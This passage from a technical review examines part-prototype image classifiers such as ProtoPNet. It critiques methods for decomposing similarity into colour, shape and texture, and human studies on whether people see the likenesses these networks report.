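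They could have averaged the local scores, but most photographs don't contain the thing that a given prototype matches. If the prototype represents a particular beak, shifting the hue of a photograph without that beak will barely change an already low score. The near-zero drop would make hue look unimportant when the beak was simply absent. So they weight each photograph's drop by its original similarity score:

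global importance = sum of (drop × original score) / sum of original scores

In another invented example, a prototype scores 4, 2 and 0.5 on three photographs, and the hue shift lowers these scores by 2, 0.5 and 0. The average drop, weighted by the original scores, is (2 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 + 0 × 0.5) / 6.5, or 1.38, compared with a plain mean of 0.83. The third photograph probably doesn't show the feature, and weighting by score reduces its weight from a third to about 8%.

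Weighting reduces the influence of irrelevant photographs but does not remove it. CUB has about 30 training photographs per species. Suppose a prototype scores 4 on each photograph of its own species and 0.5 on each of the other 5,964, and that shifting the hue lowers the first score by 2 and leaves the second unchanged. Its global hue score would be 0.08, although hue accounts for half the score wherever the feature appears. A prototype with the same dependence on hue would have a much higher global score if its feature occurred in many species. A global score therefore depends on both how much a property matters and how common the feature is, so comparing the five scores of one prototype with one another is safer than comparing the hue scores of two prototypes.

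### Results for 2,000 prototypes

Nauta and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet with a DenseNet-121 backbone on cropped CUB photographs. It labelled 78.3% of the test photographs correctly, slightly below the 80.2% that Chen and colleagues had reported with the same backbone. Nauta and colleagues could not explain the difference. They then calculated the five global scores for each of the model's 2,000 prototypes.

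Saturation and contrast had low average scores that varied little between prototypes. The scores for shape, texture and especially hue varied widely. Hue can therefore be decisive for one prototype and almost irrelevant to another, and no fixed weighting of colour and shape describes all the network's matches.

Most of the scores were positive, which Nauta and colleagues take as confirmation that weakening any property usually lowers similarity. The geometry of the latent space would produce this result anyway, because a patch that matches a prototype well already lies close to it, and a shift in almost any direction takes it further away. The similarity formula makes the drop larger for patches closer to the prototype. With ε at 0.0001, raising the squared distance by 0.001 lowers the similarity score by 2.40 if the patch was identical to the prototype, but by only 0.009 if the squared distance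 was already 0.1. The paper reports no control alteration without visual meaning, such as random noise of equal strength, which would show how much of each drop comes from the property and how much from any disturbance.

The profiles also differed between prototypes that look much the same to a person. For one photograph, the top white pelican prototype depended mainly on shape and contrast, the second and fourth on hue, and the third on texture. A user who saw only the pictures would think all four prototypes provided the same evidence.

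The most important property for a prototype overall may not be the reason for a particular match. For one published prototype, shape was the most important overall, but some test photographs matched it strongly because of their hue, texture or contrast.

### Misleading prototypes

Nauta and colleagues describe some prototypes as misleading, because a person would probably guess the wrong reason for the match. One is a green-looking patch from a spotted catbird, which scored highly against a patch of a different colour from another species. In the local scores, texture, contrast and shape were important and hue was not, so the network seems to have matched the catbird's dotted pattern.

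A second example is a prototype that shows webbed feet. Hue dominated its matches and shape had little importance, although a person would expect it to match other web-footed birds. The test photographs of other species that scored highest against the prototype showed red feet, whether or not they were webbed.

The reverse happened with a prototype that shows a red eye. Its hue score was rather low, about the same as its shape score. The most similar photographs from other species showed dark and light stripes around the eye, and the eye was sometimes black. A user who took the prototype to mean "red eye" would be puzzled by a high score for a black-eyed bird and might trust the network less.

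These two cases are the best evidence for the method. The importance scores come from altered photographs and the lookup uses unaltered ones, yet both point to the same property. But the researchers chose the examples themselves and don't say how often the scores and the lookup agree across the 2,000 prototypes. They argue, correctly, that users can't say what the network compares, but whether a prototype misleads depends on what users think it shows. The researchers did not ask anyone what the patches seemed to show, so the misreading they expect in both cases is their own guess.

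### Calibration by latent shift

Comparing hue with shape requires a way to judge when a change in one is as large as a change in the other. Nauta and colleagues used distance in the network's latent space. They adjusted the strength of each alteration until the average distance between the latent vectors of the original and altered training photographs was 0.0002 for all five properties. They chose this value by trial so that people could clearly see the changes but the network still placed the altered photographs near the originals. Stronger alterations might have produced pictures unlike any in the training data and made the scores erratic.

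This calibration largely cancels out a network's overall dependence on hue before the measurement begins. If one network is twice as sensitive to hue as another, the procedure gives it a smaller hue shift, so both networks respond equally on average. The scores can still show that one prototype depends on hue more than another does, relative to its other properties, but they can't show that this ProtoPNet depends more on hue than on contrast.

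The calibration still left clear differences between the properties, possibly because the changes are spread differently across each photograph. The average shift covers whole photographs, including patches that no prototype matches strongly. Lower contrast probably moves most patches a little. A hue shift moves a scarlet patch a long way and a grey one hardly at all, so prototypes of colourful parts would have high hue scores and the rest low ones. Hue would then have a wide range of scores without being the most important property overall.

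Researchers could instead alter colour, shape and texture until viewers judge the changes equally large. The scores would then show which property affects the network most when the changes look equal to people, which is closer to what the user of an explanation needs to know.

### Overlapping properties

The split into five scores assumes that each alteration changes only one property. Nauta and colleagues concede that denoising to reduce texture could also slightly affect shape, and that they have not measured how the properties interact.

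Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured this side effect on 800 photographs from ImageNet. They calculated how much fine detail and how much edge structure survived several kinds of smoothing, where 1 means that nothing was lost:

| Smoothing method | Texture remaining | Shape remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Non-local means denoising | 0.706 | 0.797 |
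| Bilateral filter | 0.521 | 0.796 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.349 | 0.662 |
| Median filter | 0.357 | 0.506 |

In tests by Burgert and colleagues, denoising removed about 29% of the texture and 20% of the shape. A bilateral filter, which averages nearby pixels only if their colours are similar, removed the same amount of shape but far more texture. Burgert and colleagues set the denoising filter at strength 20, while Nauta and colleagues used 4, so the damage to the bird photographs was probably much smaller. But the figures suggest that denoising separates texture from shape poorly, and that part of any texture score is due to shape.

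Denoising also removes the faint noise that cameras and file compression leave behind. The JPEG experiment showed that a ProtoPNet can respond strongly to such noise, so a high texture score might partly reflect sensitivity to file quality.

The hue alteration cannot change pure white, grey or black, because they have no hue to shift. A prototype that separates white birds from black ones would therefore have a low hue score, although viewers would say it responds to colour. Nauta and colleagues call the importance scores for the white pelican reasonable partly because the bird is typically white, but the hue scores in that example more likely come from the orange beak, or from a tint in the plumage or background.

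The stripes around the eye also don't fit neatly into any of the five properties. Denoising might smooth them, warping would bend them, and lowering the contrast would make them fainter. A user would immediately understand the word "stripes", but would instead have to infer it from a list of moderate scores.

### Problems with the checks

Nauta and colleagues tested whether the global scores generalise by recalculating them on the 5,794 test photographs and comparing the two sets of scores with Welch's t-test, which checks whether two groups have the same average. A small p-value is evidence of a difference, because it means the observed gap would be unlikely if the averages were equal. The researchers report "no significant difference" but give p-values below "3.5^-11". Read literally, that is about one in a million, and if they meant 3.5 × 10^-11, it is 35 in a trillion. Either value would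 normally indicate a significant difference.

A real difference between the training and test photographs would not be surprising, because only the training photographs include each prototype's source patch, where small shifts cause the largest drops.

Even a correct result of "no difference" would have shown little, because the test compares averages over all the prototypes. If one prototype's hue score were 0.9 on the training photographs and 0.1 on the test photographs, and another's were 0.1 and 0.9, the averages would be identical but the explanations for both prototypes would be wrong. The relevant check would have been to correlate the training and test scores across prototypes.

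The researchers also asked whether prototypes that look alike have similar profiles, which would make some of them redundant. With ten prototypes per species, there are 45 pairs for each species and 9,000 in total. They counted two prototypes as identical if the Euclidean distance between their vectors was zero, and as visually similar if it was below 0.15. This gave 63 identical pairs and 93 similar ones. Most of the similar pairs had nearly the same five scores, which the researchers see as a sign of redundancy, but a few had very different scores.

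This analysis uses closeness in latent space as a stand-in for visual similarity, although the paper's main argument is that the two can differ. The result it tests for also nearly follows from geometry. If two prototypes lie within 0.15 of each other, their distances to any patch can differ by at most 0.15, so their similarity scores will usually fall by similar amounts when a photograph changes, whatever the prototypes look like. Exceptions can arise where the score changes fastest with distance. For example, a patch identical to one prototype scores 9.21 against it but only 3.81 against a prototype 0.15 away.

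Nobody selected these pairs by eye. The researchers describe only the white pelican prototypes as looking alike to a person, and the profiles of those prototypes differed. A test of whether prototypes are redundant to a user would need people to sort them into groups that look alike, so that the researchers could compare the profiles within each group.

### The debate on texture and shape bias

Nauta and colleagues expected people and networks to differ in how they match images, partly because Robert Geirhos and colleagues had reported in 2018 that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely mainly on texture, whereas people rely mainly on shape. ProtoPNet's backbones are usually pretrained on ImageNet, as the DenseNet-121 was. If the backbone encodes mostly texture, the prototypes can compare images on little else.

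Geirhos's team used cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with elephant skin. Shape bias is the proportion of answers that name the shape, counting only answers that name either the shape or the texture. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) report a shape bias of about 0.96 for adults and typically between 0.2 and 0.4 for networks.

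Burgert and colleagues dispute the inference from these images. The borrowed textures also contain colour and pieces of outline, so an answer that matches the texture class may not be based on texture. The style-transfer software applies the texture to the background as well as the object, so the texture covers more area than the shape. People in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

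Burgert and colleagues instead removed one property at a time and measured how much accuracy survived, much as Nauta and colleagues had measured how much of a score survived. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces, with nine pieces for global shape and 36 for local shape. They smoothed texture with a bilateral filter and converted images to grey to remove colour. Twenty people and a range of networks sorted the images into 16 everyday categories. Each figure is the accuracy on altered images as a share of the accuracy on the originals:

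| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues found that a network with basic training kept about 80% of its accuracy without fine texture but only 28% when the local shape was broken up. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. Modern training methods reduced this dependence, and CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with text, came closest to people.

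Comparisons between people and networks in the same column are sound because both saw the same images. Comparisons between columns are less reliable because the alterations differ in strength, a problem Nauta and colleagues tried to solve by calibration. Burgert and colleagues found that shuffling 36 pieces left about 18% of the shape information, while the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture. The harsher alteration may explain at least part of the larger drop for shape. Burgert and colleagues also acknowledge that shuffling creates false edges where the pieces meet.

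Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined the cue-conflict images themselves in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in an image. Agreement on the textures was low, at 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The usual scoring also considers only 16 categories. When networks could choose among all their labels, they named the correct shape in 4% of the images and the correct texture in 21%. The shape-bias ratio does not reveal such low accuracy, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same ratio as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

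Their replacement test uses separate images for shape and texture, with ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. On this test, a ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, which is almost no preference, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. The new figure applies only to these 20 categories, which the team chose because they are easy to recognise. The team also judged the test partly by whether its results for various training methods matched their expectations, which is weak support if those expectations are wrong.

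Another objection is that the shape-bias ratio can rise without any improvement in the perception of shape. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) built pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, arranged, for example, as a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A network can therefore tell the two apart only by the arrangement of the pieces. It gets credit for a pair only if it names both pictures correctly. Two transformers with almost equal accuracy on ImageNet, 76% and 75%, solved 24% and 78% of the pairs respectively. The second had been trained on images with captions. Three training methods that raise the shape-bias ratio had little or no effect on this score.

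Lu and colleagues still treat reliance on texture as a basic difference between networks and people. They raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 0.34 to as much as 0.90 by starting its training with blurred, faded and low-contrast images, to imitate an infant's developing sight. *The Shape of Events* (September 2026) still used the 16-category scoring that Kim and colleagues criticise. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) reported that standard networks mainly use texture on cue-conflict images, and that training with language shifts them towards shape.

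The dispute makes it risky to explain a particular match by saying that networks prefer texture. That preference depends on the test, and whichever test is used, it also changes with the training method. Nauta and colleagues found one example that fits a texture preference and one that does not in the same network. The spotted catbird fits, since the dotted pattern seems to have outweighed colour, but the webbed feet do not.

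### Colour in bird photographs

The properties a network relies on also depend on the kind of image it is trained on. Burgert and colleagues trained the same kind of network on three types of image. Networks for everyday photographs relied most on shape, while those for medical images relied more on colour and those for aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition* (Ge, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) found that colour was the most important property overall for CUB.

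Their method makes three images from a photograph, each keeping only one property, whereas Nauta's removes a property from the photograph. The shape image records the depth of the object's surface within its outline. The texture image consists of four greyscale squares cut from inside the object. The colour image is a scrambled version of the photograph that keeps the mix of colours but no outlines. A separate network learns to classify each kind of image, and a final network combines the three and calculates how much each contributed.

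The CUB result fits the wide variation in hue scores that Nauta and colleagues found. It shows that colour is a useful clue to a bird's species, so training would reward any network for using it, but it doesn't show that a given ProtoPNet match depends on colour.

Ge and colleagues also found that the three properties carry much of the same information. On ImageNet classes they chose for their distinctive colours, the colour network labelled 82% of the images correctly, but the texture network reached 73% and the shape network 70%. On classes chosen for their distinctive shapes, the shape network reached 90%, the texture network 84% and the colour network 71%.

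This overlap is a problem for any method that alters one property at a time. If a wing patch is recognisable by either its blue or its barring, a backbone might place it near the prototype as long as one of them survives. Shifting the hue alone or smoothing the barring alone would then barely change the similarity, so colour and texture would both get low importance scores although the match depends on the two together. Testing this requires altering two properties at once. Burgert and colleagues did so for whole-image classification and found that accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower when only texture remained and almost zero when only colour remained. Nauta and colleagues leave interactions between properties to future work.

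### Later decompositions

*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski et al., 2025) surveys 53 papers, published between 2019 and 2025, on part-prototype networks and related models. It lists as an open problem that a match doesn't reveal whether the network compared shape, colour or texture. Showing several example patches for each prototype helps, but viewers must still work out what the examples have in common.

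The most direct successor to the five-way split is *LucidPPN* (2024), a network that handles colour separately from shape and texture. It avoids the calibration problem because it calculates the colour part of a match directly instead of inferring it from altered photographs. But it leaves shape and texture combined, and Elhadri and colleagues consider both overlooked.

*Personalized Interpretability* (2025) splits PIP-Net prototypes that respond to several unrelated things into their separate concepts, whereas Nauta and colleagues split a single match into visual properties. A prototype can have both kinds of ambiguity. For example, if it responds to both red feet and striped heads, an average importance score for hue would not describe either response accurately.

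## How often do people see the similarity that the model reports?

Nauta and colleagues relied on their own judgement, but other researchers have shown people a model's matches and asked whether the two patches look alike. In the largest of these studies, people accepted fewer than half of the matches from each of seven methods. Because all the studies start from reported matches, they test only whether patches with high similarity scores also look alike to people.

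### The HIVE study

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of explanation on people, two of them from part-prototype networks. One network was the ResNet-34 ProtoPNet that Hoffmann and colleagues had trained. Kim's team removed 331 of its 2,000 prototypes, and the network labelled 79.9% of the CUB test photographs correctly. The other was ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. At each fork, the network checks whether one prototype is present in the photograph and branches accordingly.

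The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each study had 50 participants in ten groups of five, and each group saw different photographs. On average, participants had heard of machine learning but knew little about it. They saw each prototype next to the region it matched and rated the pair from 1 ("not similar") to 4 ("similar"). The researchers hid the similarity scores, class weights and heatmaps to find out what people would rate as similar without help. They also replaced the species names with numbers.

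Participants gave these ratings during two tasks. In the agreement task, they saw ten photographs, each with the network's evidence for one species, and said how confident they were that the species was right. The network had labelled five of the ten correctly. In the distinction task, they saw the evidence for four candidate species and chose one. For ProtoPNet, this task used only four photographs, because the explanations took a long time to read.

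### Correlation with the scores

For ProtoTree, Kim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.06 between people's ratings and the network's scores. Correlation runs from −1 to 1, and at 0.06 a straight line through the scores would account for about 0.4% of the variation in the ratings. Some of that variation is noise, because people disagree with one another and a four-point scale is coarse, so a fair benchmark would be the correlation between one person's ratings and another's. Still, noise alone is unlikely to explain a value this close to zero.

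The ProtoPNet result is much harder to interpret. Its scores are not comparable across images, so the researchers compared rankings instead. They report a rank correlation of −0.25 for the distinction task (p = 0.49) and −0.52 for the agreement task (p = 0.12). At first sight, the negative correlations suggest that people found the network's best matches the least similar.

A negative correlation appears to indicate agreement here. The *Supplementary material for “HIVE”* reports "no significant negative correlation" and concludes that there is a gap between the network and people, which makes sense only if a negative correlation would have shown agreement. That would be the case if the researchers numbered the network's matches from 1 for the strongest, so that people's ratings should fall as the number rises. Both results therefore lean towards agreement, the second one moderately.

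Neither source gives the number of points behind these correlations, but it can be inferred from the p-values. With ten points, a rank correlation of −0.25 has a p-value of 0.49, and one of −0.52 has a p-value of 0.12. Nine or eleven points would give different p-values. ProtoPNet also has ten prototypes per species, so each point is probably the average rating that people gave to matches at one position in the network's ranking.

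With ten points, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.63 in either direction to reach the usual threshold of p = 0.05. Kim and colleagues set the threshold at p = 0.001, which requires a correlation of about 0.87. By the standard approximation, the 95% interval around −0.52 runs from −0.87 to 0.16, and the interval around −0.25 runs from −0.76 to 0.45. These ranges include close agreement, no relation and mild disagreement, so the ProtoPNet result is too weak to show whether there is a gap.

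The researchers had far more data than this. After 331 prototypes were removed, each species had about eight left. If participants rated all of them, the agreement study produced around 4,200 ratings and the distinction study around 6,700. Correlating individual ratings with ranks within each explanation would have used all of these ratings. It would also have avoided giving the ninth and tenth positions, which many species no longer had, the same weight as the others.

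The agreement result has another problem. The researchers write that they shuffled the matches to avoid influencing the ratings, and they told participants so in the distinction task. But participants in the agreement task read on the screen that the pairs ran from high similarity to low. Someone who has been told that the first row is the best match may well rate it higher. This could explain why the correlation was stronger in the agreement study, in which case the −0.25 is the cleaner estimate.

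A perfect rank correlation would show that people find a species' first match more convincing than its eighth, but all the matches could still look poor to them.

### Choosing a species from the pictures

The distinction task is better evidence about ProtoPNet, because it tests whether people's sense of likeness leads them to the same species as the network. Participants, who had only pictures to go by, chose the correct species 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The network had labelled all four photographs correctly, so participants agreed with it more often than chance but disagreed almost half the time. In a simplified version of the task with ProtoTree, participants chose correctly 33.8% of the time, also above chance.

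Some of this agreement may have little to do with the patches, because the explanations also showed the photographs the prototypes came from, and participants could have compared whole birds instead. Scores varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 30 points for ProtoPNet. With four photographs, each person could only score 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

On the four-point scale, participants gave ProtoPNet's prototypes an average of 2.9, just short of "somewhat similar", for the species they chose and 2.1 for those they rejected. Kim and colleagues take the difference as a sign that people understood how the network reasons, since participants chose the species whose prototypes looked most like the photograph. People may also have settled on a species first and then rated its prototypes generously.

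In the agreement task, people correctly judged whether the model's label was right 60.0% of the time for ProtoPNet and 53.6% for ProtoTree. Guessing would give 50%, and the ProtoTree figure is not reliably above that. Across all the photographs, people's confidence in the label was slightly above the neutral point, although half the labels were wrong. The researchers call this confirmation bias, because people tend to believe a prediction that comes with an explanation. If people were also too ready to accept the matches, their similarity ratings in this task would be somewhat too high.

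Participants also thought they understood the networks well. They rated their understanding at 4.1 out of 5 after reading the introduction to the ProtoPNet distinction task, and still at 3.7 after learning their scores.

Participants may also have rated the pairs hastily. The ProtoPNet distinction task took 10.9 minutes on average. If participants rated every prototype of every candidate, they rated about 130 pairs at roughly five seconds each, including time spent on the instructions.

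### Accepting or rejecting a match

In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) asked people to make choices instead of giving ratings. They trained six part-prototype networks with the same ResNet-18 backbone on three sets of images: CUB's birds, 196 models of car, and seven groups of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves from ImageNet. As a baseline, they added ACE, which isn't a classifier. It cuts images into pieces and groups the pieces whose vectors are close together, so two pieces from the same group can be used in place of a match.

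The networks differ in how they learn or use their prototypes. Of these networks, HIVE tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. TesNet requires the prototypes of a class to be at right angles in latent space, so that they represent different things. SPARROW also tries to make its prototypes distinct. Deformable ProtoPNet lets the parts of a prototype shift, and ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes.

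For each test image, the researchers took the prototypes that mattered most to the network's decision and outlined the matched regions along the heatmap instead of drawing ProtoPNet's rectangle. Each task on Mechanical Turk showed two matches side by side, usually from different methods. In one experiment, workers had to pick the match whose two regions looked more alike. In another, they could also answer "Both" or "None", so each match could be judged separately. Workers first had to answer seven practice questions correctly. In every batch of ten tasks, two had answers that the researchers had set beforehand.

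A separate pair of experiments used the same format to test the prototypes without their matches. Workers judged whether the marked region showed a relevant, identifying part of the animal or car. The researchers also ran a test in which people guessed the network's label from its explanation. Here are the results for all the methods:

| Method | Prototypes accepted on their own | Matches accepted | Matches preferred over a rival's | Network's label guessed correctly |
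|---|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 71.9% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | 51.9% | Not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 64.5% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.3% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 46.1% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | 22.6% | Not tested |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 43.9% | 85.4% |

The second column of figures comes from 1,984 comparisons, each with two matches. The head-to-head percentages that Davoodi and colleagues publish imply that workers accepted 245 of 570 matches from TesNet and 217 of 537 from ProtoPNet. The difference between the two networks is small enough to be due to chance. Across all seven methods, workers accepted 1,430 of 3,968 matches, or 36%, so they must have answered "None" in at least 554 of the 1,984 comparisons.

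TesNet is the most informative case because workers found nearly all of its prototypes meaningful. Poor prototypes therefore can't explain why workers rejected 57% of its matches, so the failure lies in the comparison between the prototype and the new image. In the head-to-head tests, workers preferred TesNet's prototypes to ProtoPNet's 69.5% of the time, but they preferred its matches only 49.6% of the time.

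Of the networks that came after ProtoPNet, only TesNet had its matches accepted more often. Several of the later networks were meant to make prototypes easier to understand, and SPARROW was meant to make them "semantically coherent". Workers accepted fewer of SPARROW's matches than ProtoPNet's, and also fewer of its prototypes when judged without the matches.

### Interpreting the 40%

The instructions asked workers to choose regions that were "conceptually closer", not regions that looked more alike, and gave a face matched to a cat's paws as an example of what not to select. This wording favours matches between the same body part. Two beaks of different colours are conceptually close, but a red foot and a red flower are not, even if a person would immediately see that both are red. Nauta and colleagues' webbed-feet prototype, which matched red feet, would probably pass this test because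 both patches show feet, although the network hardly used that similarity to match them.

The acceptance rate can therefore be wrong in both directions as a measure of perceptual similarity. Workers may have rejected matches with an obvious resemblance in colour or texture, and accepted matches that a network made for reasons they couldn't see. The published percentages don't show which error was more common.

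The "Both" and "None" answers are also ambiguous. The instructions first told workers to select the closer pair, then to answer "Both" if both pairs had similar regions. A worker who thought one match was good and the other passable could reasonably have selected only the good one. This would lower the acceptance rates, but probably not by much. Workers who judged prototypes in the same format accepted between 52% and 95% of them, so they were willing to say "Both" when both seemed good.

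The study has no control condition with random matches. If workers had judged patches from two randomly chosen birds, they might have accepted 5% of the pairs or 25%, since many random pairs would show feathers on both sides. ACE comes closest to a baseline, and ProtoPNet beat it by only about ten points. But ACE's pairs are also grouped by latent vectors, so they should look more alike than random ones.

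Screening probably affected the result as well. Davoodi and colleagues admitted only workers who gave the expected answer to every practice question. This kept out careless workers, but also people who judged similarity differently from the researchers. The percentages therefore measure how often the networks agree with people who share the researchers' standard.

On the other hand, the choice of matches favoured the networks. Workers saw the matches that contributed most to each decision, which the networks scored as strong. The six networks were also reasonably accurate. Each labelled at least 70% of images correctly on birds and cars and at least 90% on the animals from ImageNet, except for ProtoPool, which reached only 49.5% on cars.

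Both this study and HIVE rely on crowd workers and mostly on pictures of familiar things. Davoodi and colleagues argue that a worker needs to know what a bird is, but not how to tell 200 species apart. This is reasonable for judging whether two patches look alike to an ordinary person. But we can learn little from the workers' answers about specialists, who may see a likeness that a layperson misses or dismiss one that a layperson accepts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation and say they would ideally have asked bird experts.

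### Following the vote without seeing the likeness

The last column of the table seems to contradict the low acceptance rates. People guessed ProtoPNet's label correctly from its explanations 96.0% of the time, even though workers accepted only 40.4% of its matches.

What participants could see explains this. For each test image, the researchers displayed the ten prototypes with the strongest matches, in order. Each row showed the prototype, the matched region, the prototype's class number, and a confidence level relative to the strongest match, which was set at 100%. The researchers told participants to look at the class numbers and guess which one the AI had predicted.

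Suppose six of the ten rows show the number 17, with confidence levels between 75% and 100%, and the other four rows show four different numbers. A participant can tell that the answer is 17 by counting the rows, without looking at the photographs or judging whether a matched wing looks like the prototype's wing. Participants were paid only if they did well above chance, which gave them a reason to use the easiest clue.

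The results for the other networks support this interpretation. ProtoPool's label was the hardest to guess, at 48.8%. Its prototypes belong to several classes each, so every row in its explanations had three numbers instead of one. ProtoPool also spreads its decisions over many prototypes. When the researchers kept only the ten strongest for each image, 12% of its predictions on CUB stayed the same. They excluded every image whose prediction changed, so the displayed rows were always enough to determine the label.

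HIVE's distinction task hid the scores and weights, so participants had to rely on the pictures. They chose the network's species 54.5% of the time, compared with about 96% in the later study. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the HIVE participants chose between the four species that the network had ranked highest, which are likely to look alike, and because the networks had different backbones. But the 41-point gap suggests that participants in the later study relied mostly on the numbers. A direct test would show people the same rows with the photographs blanked out. If they still guessed about 96% of the labels, the pictures would have contributed nothing.

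Davoodi and colleagues treat the 96% as evidence that people understand the decision process, and in a limited sense they do. They can see which class collected the most support and which prototypes provided it, which an ordinary neural network doesn't show. But a case-based explanation is meant to let people check the evidence as well as the count, and they can confirm the count without knowing whether the evidence is sound.

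A person who follows the vote but doesn't see the likeness also has no good way to catch mistakes. Most of the network's labels are right, but people reject most of its matches. Matches therefore often look wrong even when the label is right, so a strange match is only weak evidence of a mistake. This fits the HIVE agreement task, in which people judged the correctness of ProtoPNet's labels only ten points better than chance.

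A network can classify well with matches that look nothing alike. On the seven-class ImageNet set, a TesNet with only seven prototypes, one per class, reached about 88% accuracy, although the prototypes bore very little resemblance to the regions they matched. One reason is that the network labels an image correctly if it is closer to the right class's prototype than to the other six, even if it is far from all seven. If the squared distance is 40 to the right class's prototype and 45 or more to the others, the label is correct, and the display will still present that prototype as what the image "looks like".

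They advise looking at the whole set of top prototypes, because the others may explain a decision better than the strongest one. If the 40% rate held for the whole list, an explanation with ten matches would contain about four that people accept. The user would still have to decide how to interpret the other six, which also count towards the label.

### The objections to HIVE

Davoodi and colleagues designed their study partly as a correction to HIVE. They object that HIVE tested only two part-prototype networks on one data set, and that its four-point ratings are unreliable because people don't agree on what each point means. Having workers choose between "Both" and "None" reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because they still have to decide how similar is similar enough. A yes-or-no answer also doesn't record the degrees of similarity needed for a correlation.

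They also criticise HIVE for using class labels to judge the quality of prototypes without evidence that the participants could tell bird species apart. This objection applies to the distinction and agreement tasks, but not to the correlations, which don't depend on the labels. HIVE also displayed ProtoPNet's rectangles, which can cover more than the region that the network matched, so the display could have lowered some of the ratings.

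Their remaining objection is that HIVE did not follow the networks' own procedure, because it sorted the prototypes by class and hid the scores. HIVE's choice is easier to defend here, since hiding the scores was the only way to find out what people see in the pictures. Showing the scores makes the test more faithful to the network, but then a correct guess no longer shows that anyone saw a likeness. The two designs test different things, and the disagreement between them comes mainly from treating both results as measures of "interpretability".

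Despite their differences, both studies suggest that people often don't see the similarity ProtoTree reports. HIVE found almost no relation between ProtoTree's scores and people's ratings, and workers in the later study accepted only 35.0% of its matches, although they accepted 89.6% of its prototypes. For ProtoPNet, HIVE's correlation is inconclusive, so the evidence for a gap comes mainly from the later study's 40.4% figure.

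### Prototypes on their own

Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, ran a smaller study with 15 people and ten everyday classes from ImageNet. Participants had to name a class after seeing its prototypes, and they were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% with ProtoTree. Many of the prototypes ProtoTree uses for a class don't belong to that class. But participants found only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's "totally useful" for identifying the class.

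The 98% is less impressive than it looks because many prototypes in this data set show most of the object. A person who sees a whole snowmobile can answer "snowmobile" without understanding the network. The study also doesn't include new images to match with the prototypes, so it measures only whether people can recognise what a prototype shows.

The researchers inspected some matches themselves. A prototype of skis matched the wheels and tracks of snowmobiles in test photographs, and sometimes the whole vehicle. A prototype of a rusty blackbird's neck had its strongest matches on the eyes, beak and neck. The researchers conclude that most prototypes match patches that are somewhat similar, but that a prototype by itself rarely shows a distinct, recognisable thing. Davoodi and colleagues found nearly the reverse for TesNet and ProtoTree, where people accepted the prototypes far more often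 than their matches. The researchers who called the matches "somewhat similar" may also have been more lenient than a stranger would be.

*This Looks Like Those* (2023) tested whether people do better when they see several example patches for each prototype instead of one. The group given the new explanations scored 62.1%, and the group given ProtoPNet's scored 51.5%, a significant difference (p = 0.003). The ProtoPNet score was not reliably better than guessing (p = 0.288, consistent with a chance level of 50%). The study measured how well people used the explanations, so it doesn't show that they saw more similarity in the matches.

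### Ratings for image segmentation

More recently, Adamczyk, Zapala and colleagues (2026) asked the same kind of question in *PiPS* about segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel instead of the image as a whole. They explain an already trained segmentation network by finding directions in its latent space that respond strongly to small regions. For each direction, their software shows the region of the new image with the strongest response, alongside training patches that also respond strongly. The network doesn't decide by comparing patches, so it is not a case-based image model in the strict sense, but the software still presents the region as similar to those patches.

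In the study, 26 participants aged 20 to 50, with no particular background, rated explanations of scenes with several objects. On a five-point scale, their ratings of visual similarity had an average of 3.15 and a median of 3. The researchers call 3 the neutral midpoint and describe the average as positive. In the questionnaire, 3 stood for "partially similar", 4 for "similar" and 2 for "rather dissimilar". A median of 3 therefore means that at most half of the ratings were "similar" or higher. This is not far from the 40% of matches that workers accepted for ProtoPNet, although the questions and images were different.

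The researchers report that the average is significantly above the midpoint of 3 (p = 0.043), but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Their test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, adds up the ranks of the differences from the midpoint. With one value for each of 26 people, the sum could be at most 351. They report 3,410.5, so they must have entered every rating separately, as if each came from a different person. Ratings from the same person tend to be similar, and treating them as independent makes p-values too small. The result is only just significant, so it might not remain significant after a correction. The ratings also differed significantly between images, so the average could have been below 3 with a different set of scenes.

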